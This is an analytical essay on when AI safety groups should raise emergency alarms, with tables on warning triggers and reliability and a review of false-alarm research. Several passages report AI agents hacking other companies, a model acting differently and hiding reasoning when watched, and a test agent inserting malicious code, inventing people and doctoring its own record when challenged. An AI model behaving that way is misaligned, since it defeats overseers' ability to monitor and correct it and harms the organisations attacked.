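Ajeya Cotra raised the alarm and asked for better evidence in the same period. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that she said the discussion urgently needed "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence". Someone who thinks the probability is well above the threshold can warn people at once and still want to know whether she is right.

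The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, said METR's report influenced its November forecasts more than anything else. Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, moved up his median date for an AI that could take over AI research, from about 2030 to 2027, according to Mowshowitz. He and his colleagues said that if that date was right, it was "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow frontier development.

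A forecaster whose median was 2030 probably already gave 2027 more than a 5 per cent chance, so the simple rule would have justified a call before November. The report may instead have mattered because it gave forecasters outside evidence to show sceptics, which would make a call more likely to work and so raise B. However, none of the forecasters has described the decision in these terms.

### Four kinds of trigger

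| Trigger | What people learn from it | Who controls the date | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| An incident | How AI systems behave and what damage they can do | Nobody, though a company may delay disclosure | The first account may be wrong |
| A measured capability | How quickly AI is improving | Evaluators and the companies that give them access | Experts dispute what the measurement means |
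| An inside disclosure | What staff have seen before the public | The person who speaks | Outsiders often cannot check it |
| A political date | When officials or investors can act | A government, the UN or a company, usually in advance | It is no evidence of danger |

Incidents get the most attention, but a group that responds within days has to rely on early reports. After the July break-in, FLI and the Center for AI Safety told readers that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. The groups were right that the agents had escaped and attacked another company, but the outside investigation later showed that they were mostly wrong about why.

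Some incidents also stay hidden for months. According to the Center for AI Safety, Anthropic's models had been breaking into other organisations' systems since as early as April, but Anthropic found this out only when it checked after OpenAI's disclosure. A group that waits for an incident before making an emergency call depends on companies to notice and report it.

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who founded the security consultancy Gladstone AI, expect that only a much worse incident will bring the United States and China to an agreement. In *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, they told Shapira that they expected a death toll. Jeremie's example was a month-long power cut affecting 93 million people and killing two million. They want governments to prepare now, because the United States cannot yet confidently verify that China has stopped. Preparing now is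 sensible, but a group could not responsibly hold back its warning until such an incident, because many people would already have died and the damage might be irreversible.

Measurements are less dramatic and more disputed. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google contradict the forecasts of imminent superintelligence. He found that from June to October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario and METR's trend predicted. He used little data from Anthropic because the company had not released enough, so he and METR could both be right about the companies they studied. Campaigners who tell a senator that "AI progress has doubled" should expect the senator's staff to know Naam's objections.

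An insider's disclosure is only as persuasive as the person who makes it. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #195* that Jacob Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic to warn people and later pledged to donate his shares in the company. This makes it harder to accuse him of profiting from the publicity. But a resignation shows only what one employee believes, and a colleague with the same information may have decided to stay.

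Organisers can plan around a political date because they know it in advance. The Center for AI Safety could prepare its statement for the share sale, and protesters could plan to be outside Anthropic that day. METR's report was less fortunately timed, coming out two days after the midterm elections, when Mother Jones found the news still full of the results. Christiano gave his warning, the most alarming statement of the month, in a lecture series whose organisers must have booked him some time before, so its date probably depended partly on the lecture schedule.

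A group can decide whether to make an emergency call based on the evidence, then time it to coincide with a suitable occasion. This works if the next occasion is a few weeks away, but someone who agrees with Christiano would consider six months too long to wait.

### Naming the tripwire in advance

A tripwire is an event that a group or company names beforehand as the trigger for a planned response. Naming the event early reduces the temptation to explain away bad news, and it protects a campaign group from the accusation that it would have raised the alarm whatever happened.

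Anthropic has named a threshold, which Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. In August, it did not believe it had reached the threshold. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that, after reading METR's November report, Cotra thought Anthropic had reached it. ETV Bharat reported that the analysis Sam McCandlish promised was also meant to cover where Anthropic stood relative to its policy.

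The dispute was predictable, because METR's estimate of 1.9 was just below the threshold of 2 and its confidence interval extended to both sides. If a tripwire requires a best estimate of at least 2, Anthropic has not crossed it. If it requires only a realistic chance that the true value is 2 or more, Anthropic has crossed it. If it requires near certainty, Anthropic may be a long way off. Whoever writes a tripwire therefore has to specify how sure people must be that the threshold has been reached. If a missed danger would do twenty times as much harm as a false alarm, they should require only a realistic chance.

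Groups also have to choose a measurement that people trust. In the spring, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) questioned Anthropic's reasoning about the same danger. METR pointed out that people answering surveys of this kind are often poorly calibrated, and that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely. A company that watched only for complete automation could miss the acceleration.

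Tests of the models themselves can fail too. Outside testers found that OpenAI's Astra model recognised about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that the testers told OpenAI they could not tell whether the model was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI had also written into its safety framework in 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A tripwire with such a clause may stop applying just when competition makes it most necessary.

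Forecasts are poor triggers for an emergency call because they move in both directions. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Three months later, in the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for the same milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's summer update (2026) moved its dates slightly earlier again. The forecasters deserve credit for revising their estimates, but a campaign that followed them automatically might have called off its alarm in December and raised it again three months later. It would do better to require two successive updates in the same direction, or a forecast confirmed by a separate measurement.

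### Who has the authority to call?

Each AI safety group decides for itself when to make an emergency call. The field has no agreed criteria for an emergency and no official who can declare one on its behalf. In public health, by contrast, the director-general of the World Health Organization declares an international emergency after consulting a committee of experts, under criteria that governments agreed beforehand. Without an equivalent in AI, readers have to work out which groups' warnings to take seriously.

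The US government might take on part of this role. According to the Center for AI Safety, the FRONTIER Act as introduced would let the government suspend the development, release or internal use of models that present an "imminent catastrophic risk". Officials would still need to learn about the risk from a company, an evaluator or an employee.

Campaign groups could set up a modest version themselves by naming a small panel of evaluators and scientists, publishing the criteria, and agreeing to issue a joint call only if most of the panel thought developers had met them. A majority rule would reduce the unilateralist's curse, and journalists would more easily recognise a single text as unusual. But MIRI, which sees the emergency as permanent, would have little reason to wait for a vote. The same is true of any group that thought the panel was too close to the companies.

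### Access, money and the law

METR is an obvious candidate for such a panel because it has seen more of Anthropic's data than other outsiders, but it needs the company's permission for that access. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic has promised six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. An evaluator that called for Anthropic to stop might not be given access again. METR published an alarming estimate anyway, which counts in its favour, but left it to individuals such as Cotra to say how frightened they were.

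Government employees face similar restraints. According to Shapira, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse left the UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, after a year in communications so that she could speak freely. Groups hoping for money from Anthropic's founders also have a reason to be careful, and some reportedly declined to sign the November statement for that reason.

American tax law restricts what many of the groups can do. As charities, FLI, MIRI and the Center for AI Safety may not support or oppose election candidates, and they may spend only a limited amount on lobbying, which means trying to influence particular legislation. If a charity opts for fixed limits and spends $2 million a year, it may use up to $250,000 of that for lobbying, including no more than $62,500 for urging the public to contact legislators.

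A charity can therefore warn that superintelligence is near, or ask companies to pause, without using any of this allowance, but asking senators to pass a bill uses some of it. The limit on appeals to the public matters most in an emergency, when a group might want to spend most of its budget in a month on getting people to call Congress. MIRI does only limited work in Washington because of these limits. Other groups have set up separate organisations that can lobby more freely. The Center for AI Safety's political arm, for example, signed the September letter to the Senate.

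Groups can gather signatures quickly. "Pacing the Frontier" appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, and the statement against Anthropic appeared less than two weeks after METR's report. The organisers probably had to start drafting before either event to move that fast. More than 200 participants in the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly adopted a declaration that summer calling for, among other things, efforts to make a coordinated slowdown possible. This was easier to organise because they were already at the same meeting.

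Even on Christiano's shortest timescale of six months, a group could spend two weeks collecting signatures and have more than five months left. Congress, by contrast, had not passed the AI Kill Switch Act four months after its sponsors introduced it.

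## Do repeated warnings lose their force or backfire?

By late 2026, Congress had heard several warnings about AI but had not passed a law on frontier safety. A group planning another warning has to consider whether people will believe it less than the last one. Some critics say the warnings do harm even when people believe them.

### What a reader should learn from a group's record

Suppose that one period in twenty contains a real emergency and that a group warns in 90 per cent of emergencies. Over 2,000 periods, it would warn in 90 of the 100 emergencies. If it also warns in 30 per cent of the 1,900 quiet periods, it raises 570 false alarms, so only 90 of its 660 warnings are right. A warning from this group should then raise a reader's estimate of the chance of an emergency from 5 per cent to about 14 per cent. If the group warns in only 5 per cent of quiet periods, 90 of its 185 warnings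 are right, and a warning should raise the estimate to about 49 per cent.

| How often the group warns in quiet periods | Reader's belief after a warning | Share of the group's warnings that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 49 per cent | 51 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 14 per cent | 86 per cent |
| Always, as it does in emergencies | 5 per cent | 95 per cent |

Even the careful group's warnings are wrong about half the time because emergencies are rare, so one false alarm doesn't prove bad judgement. A group that warns constantly may be right about the danger, but its warnings don't help readers predict when the danger will arrive.

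Readers rarely know how careful a group is. A reader might think it equally likely that a group raises false alarms in 5 per cent or in 30 per cent of quiet periods. The group's first warning should raise her belief that the danger is real from 5 to about 21 per cent. If that warning turns out to be false, the odds are now six to one that the group is the careless kind, and its next warning should raise her belief from 5 to only about 15 per cent. The group can repair its reputation by not raising false alarms, but it would take about six quiet periods without one to bring the odds back to even.

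A low probability can justify a response, just as it can justify a call. If ignoring a real emergency would be ten times as bad as responding to a false one, even the careless group's warning should be enough. The philosopher Huw Price makes a similar case about AI in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), arguing that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be to be safely ignored. He quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas's example of emergency rooms, which accept a very high rate of false positives so as not to miss a heart attack. Hospitals can afford this because checking one more patient costs little, but a government could not slow down an industry every time somebody was worried.

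### Research on false alarms

In the 1980s, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz threatened volunteers with painful shocks and then cancelled the shocks. He found that each false alarm made the warnings less credible, according to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*.

Tornado warnings provide better evidence from outside the laboratory, because American forecasters issue many of them and about three-quarters are false. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornado deaths and injuries from 1986 to 2004 in places with different false-alarm ratios, the share of warnings that no tornado followed. All else being equal, an increase of one standard deviation in this ratio raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent and injuries by 14 to 32 per cent. Simmons and Sutter inferred that people had responded less to the warnings, but they had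 no data on what anyone did.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people within a month of the storm what they had done. Residents of counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to take shelter, as Simmons and Sutter would predict. But few residents knew how unreliable their warnings were. About 65 per cent rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although in most areas more than half of warnings were false alarms. Those who thought false alarms were common were no less likely to protect themselves. This is hard to explain if people stop responding because they have noticed the errors, and Trainor and colleagues urged significant caution about their result. Most earlier research on hurricanes, tornadoes and floods had found no false-alarm effect.

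Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed more than 4,000 adults in the south-eastern United States and found no link between a county's actual false-alarm ratio for tornado warnings and whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to act. But the ratios varied little between counties. The average was about 87 per cent, and roughly 30 per cent of participants lived in counties where every tornado warning in the previous five years had been false. The differences may have been too small for residents to notice.

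Researchers can also disagree about what a single experiment means. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn of the University of Washington tested how false alarms affect people's willingness to take precautions in bad weather. An account on PreventionWeb called the result the first evidence that false alarms contribute to people ignoring weather warnings. Lim and colleagues count the same experiment as evidence against an effect, because reducing false alarms did not significantly improve compliance.

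In a 2023 experiment that Nautilus describes, Katharina Hembach-Stunden and colleagues gave participants points to spend on protection over ten simulated seasons. Participants spent less when the forecasts often raised false alarms. When the forecasts often missed extreme seasons, participants stopped trusting reassurance and spent more whatever the latest forecast was, so forecasters can also lose credibility by failing to warn.

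Research suggests that people respond somewhat less to warnings after false alarms, but it doesn't show that they generally stop listening after a few. In one extreme case, a siren in Carnation, a small town in Washington state, falsely announced a dam failure eight times in four years, and the mayor would drive to the evacuation site and find that nobody else was coming. After Hawaii's false missile alert in 2018, some residents said they would never again trust the agency that sent it, while others said they would be better prepared next time.

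Warning less often also has risks. After American forecasters raised their threshold for tornado warnings, The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported that they were missing more tornadoes and giving people less time to take cover. Simmons saw merit in the change, though he and Sutter had estimated in 2009 that neither accepting more missed storms to reduce false alarms nor doing the reverse would reduce casualties.

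Forecasters can more easily change how they phrase a warning. LeClerc and Joslyn found that people were more likely to trust and follow warnings that included a probability, according to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015). Being open about mistakes may also help. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises agencies that transparency can reduce scepticism about both the message and its source. Many people Trainor and colleagues interviewed already distinguished a reasonable warning about an event that didn't happen from a warning that forecasters should not have issued.

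### How far do AI warnings resemble weather warnings?

People know by the evening after a tornado warning whether the tornado came. Over the years, researchers can collect hundreds of these results and calculate how often the forecasters were right. AI safety groups have published perhaps a dozen major statements, and nobody can say when to count a warning about extinction as wrong, so the audience cannot learn from past statements how reliable the warnings are.

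Governments may also have less patience with false alarms about AI than families in Alabama have with false tornado warnings, because they would have to give up more to act on them. A family that shelters after a dozen false warnings loses a few hours, while a government that restricts AI development gives up money and perhaps a lead over a rival.

Precautions also make an AI warning harder to judge because they may prevent the disaster, whereas taking shelter has no effect on whether a tornado arrives. If a company responds to a letter by improving its security and no disaster follows, critics can call the letter a false alarm and its organisers can say it worked, but neither side could prove its case.

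Americans also get their official tornado warnings from one agency, which uses one definition of an error. AI warnings come from nonprofits, professors, employees and chief executives who disagree with one another, so one person's failed prediction may damage the reputation of people who never made it.

Volcanoes may be a closer comparison, because eruptions are rare and evacuations are expensive. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* argues that people stop complying mainly when they read alerts as yes-or-no predictions that keep failing, and suggests presenting alerts as signs of raised risk. The organisers of most AI letters have presented their warnings in roughly this way, though they have rarely said how high they think the risk is.

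### Were the earlier AI letters false alarms?

None of the main letters from 2015 to July 2026 predicted a catastrophe by a particular date. Most asserted a risk or asked for research or time to prepare. The Red Lines deadline was for governments to reach an agreement. In its 2025 statement, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) said companies aimed to build superintelligence within the coming decade, which was a claim about their goals. "Pacing the Frontier" likewise reported only what companies believed about their own progress.

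Critics often describe these texts as more specific than they were. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the British campaign Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) wrote that the industry had been calling "unimaginable risks" imminent for years and that "none of that has come to pass". For the first claim, he linked to a news story on the 2023 extinction warning, whose signatories had not called anything imminent. His other examples include Bill Gates's prediction that spam would disappear and Elon Musk's that a man would walk on Mars. These are reasons to distrust technology executives' forecasts, but they are not failed warnings about AI.

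The critics have a better case against individuals, such as Max Tegmark of FLI, who in 2023 relayed forecasts of artificial general intelligence that proved too early. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Gary Marcus approvingly quotes the writer Casey Mock, who calls such people's predictions "nearly without exception, wrong". Ball (2026) says in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong and that working in the industry makes them less reliable.

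The sceptics' record is not perfect either. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander accuses Pinker, a psychologist, of doubting at each stage since GPT-2 in 2019 that AI would become any more capable. Alexander was arguing against Pinker and chose the examples, so the accusation calls for some caution. But anyone who held that view would have failed to predict most of the progress of the past seven years.

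The incidents of 2026 also confirm part of the organisers' warnings. FLI had warned in 2023 that developers could not reliably control their systems. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes a test at the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, invented several people to get the code approved, and edited its earlier activity to look harmless when somebody challenged it. Moody objects to the word "rogue" because he thinks it treats software too much like a person. Nobody died in these incidents, so they confirm the warnings about control much more than the warnings about extinction.

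FLI and the other organisers have avoided being proved wrong partly by leaving out dates, though this also means they can't be proved right. Several of those who spoke in autumn 2026 took more of a risk. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. If it has not arrived by November 2027, that will be only weak evidence against his forecast, since he thought it probably wouldn't. A reader who had considered his forecast and a sceptic's 1 per cent equally likely to be right should then give his about a 40 per cent chance of being right. But many readers will probably remember only that he raised an alarm and nothing happened.

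People had not stopped listening to repeated warnings by then. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* finds it odd that Jacob Coxon's resignation drew so much attention, because people had been making the same claims for years. It suggests he may have been the last straw after growing unease about AI. The break-ins had also given people a new reason to listen.

### Does talk of extinction distract people from present harms?

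In a June 2023 editorial, *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI was already causing problems. Marcus, who had signed the pause letter in 2023, made a similar criticism in September 2026. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, he wrote that constant attention to fantasies about the end of the world had made AI's existing harms worse.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides experimental evidence against the claim that warnings of AI catastrophe distract individual readers from present harms. Compared with a control group that read no headlines, participants who read headlines about catastrophe thought AI more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently worry less about present harms.

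One result did favour the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses across the experiments, so chance could have produced three or four results that looked significant. After they corrected for this, the drop was of borderline significance, and it did not appear in the third and largest experiment.

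The experiments measured what people said just after reading five headlines, so they don't show how somebody responds to reading about extinction every week for three years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, notes that the experiments leave open whether talk of catastrophe diverts funding, expertise or regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can overlook documented harms. To test for such a diversion, researchers would have to follow hearings, grants and enforcement over several years.

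Price replies to *Nature* that regulators need to deal with both kinds of risk and that decisions about one will constrain the other, though he admits that time and money are limited. The two concerns compete when a legislature can pass only one bill, and a group that demands an emergency response to superintelligence is asking for its own concern to come first. They compete less when one request, such as liability for harm, serves both.

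### Are the warnings advertising?

Jones calls the warnings "criti-hype", by which he means exaggerated self-criticism that promotes the power of a technology. The technology critic Paris Marx argues much the same in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, published alongside an opposing essay by Nate Soares of MIRI. *Nature* suggested in 2023 that the image of an all-powerful machine attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry.

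Some people distrust the companies but accept the warning. After several chief executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, the digital rights group Fight for the Future issued a statement, *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). Its director, Evan Greer, said people could not really trust anything "these self-interested billionaires" said, but should believe their warning that the technology was dangerous. She wanted strict regulation soon, written with independent experts and the communities most affected. She also warned against rules that would entrench the largest companies or undermine open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt.

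Greer's position avoids the common mistake of assuming that a warning is false because a company gains from it. A lock manufacturer gains from accurate news about burglaries. The company's motive is a reason to look for confirmation from somebody who doesn't gain. University scientists with nothing to sell have given the same warning, which doesn't make it correct but does count against the idea that marketing departments invented it.

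Even sincere warnings can help a company sell its products. Marcus thinks most of the people who warned about AI meant well but gave the companies free publicity, and that their independence made it more convincing, though he offers no figures. The rise in Anthropic's shares when it announced its training delay fits the idea but doesn't prove it. Researchers could test it by showing investors or customers the same product with and without a warning about extinction and comparing what they would pay.

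The charge that companies seek regulation that favours them is easier to check, because people can read what a company asks for. A licence that only a rich company can afford would keep out smaller competitors. Liability for harm, or a limit on the largest training runs, would mainly affect the leading companies. A chief executive's signature on a letter is therefore most worrying when the request is vague enough to become a rule that keeps out smaller competitors.

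### Do experts lose trust when they take political sides?

In October 2020, *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) reports an experiment conducted the following summer with 4,260 Americans. Half were told about the endorsement, and the other half read about the journal's new page design.

Among Donald Trump's supporters, those who learned of the endorsement rated *Nature* 0.85 standard deviations lower as an informed source and 0.63 lower as an unbiased one. Their trust in American scientists generally also fell, though by much less (0.13 and 0.16 standard deviations). When Zhang offered everyone articles about how well vaccines worked against new variants of Covid, about 23 per cent of this group asked for the one from *Nature*, compared with 37 per cent of the Trump supporters who had read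 about the page design. The endorsement raised Biden supporters' trust in *Nature* only slightly, and hardly anyone changed their mind about either candidate.

Zhang measured the effect only once, immediately after people read the message, so it may have faded later. *Nature* is also much better known than any AI safety group.

An open letter usually requests a policy rather than endorsing a candidate, which seems to be safer. Zhang cites an experiment by John Kotcher and colleagues in which climate scientists lost little or no credibility when they argued for particular climate policies. He explains the difference with Simon Donner's scale, on which scientists risk more trust as they move from stating facts towards telling people which political tactics to use. A call for independent audits is well below an endorsement on this scale, and even a call to ban superintelligence is a request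 for a policy.

But some voters may come to hear a request for a ban on superintelligence as support for one side, because Bernie Sanders has made a ban his own cause and Trump has called the danger a hoax. FLI had some protection against this because both Steve Bannon and Susan Rice signed its call for a prohibition. A group with backing from both sides might also lose more trust if it took sides later. In Zhang's experiment, trust fell two to three times as much among Trump supporters who had not expected *Nature* to endorse anyone as among those who were sure it had.

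### Can alarm speed up a race?

Marcus's most serious charge is that people who wanted to slow AI down have accelerated it. He argues that they insisted language models would soon change the world, which helped convince the White House that the models were critical to national survival. He thinks this may partly explain why the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, pressed Anthropic so hard in early 2026 to allow military uses of its models.

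The mechanism is plausible because a warning contains two claims, that AI will be extremely powerful and that nobody will be able to control it. A government that believes both has a reason to hold back and to want its rivals to hold back too. If it believes only the first, it has a reason to build the technology before they do. Trump's public position in 2026 was close to the second case. He dismissed the danger while insisting that the United States must stay ahead.

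Scientists' warnings have helped to start a weapons programme before. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted largely by Leo Szilard, which told President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible and hinted that Germany was working on one. Roosevelt set up a small committee, but the work became a huge project only after British scientists reported in 1941 that a bomb was feasible, so the letter was at most one cause among several. Unlike the people Marcus criticises, Szilard wanted the United States to act, but in 1945 he petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb.

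There is hardly any evidence that warnings about AI have backfired. Marcus qualifies his claim about Hegseth with "perhaps in part", and he cites no official who says a safety group's warning persuaded him to speed up. Officials had many other reasons to think AI was important, including the companies' lobbying, the popularity of ChatGPT and China's investment in the technology. Warnings also did not always push governments apart. China and the United States both joined the Bletchley agreement in 2023, although they kept competing.

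Researchers could learn more by giving groups of officials different versions of the same warning, one with only the claim about power, one with only the claim about control and one with both, and asking each group whether its country should speed up. Internal government papers would be even better evidence, but most will stay closed for years.
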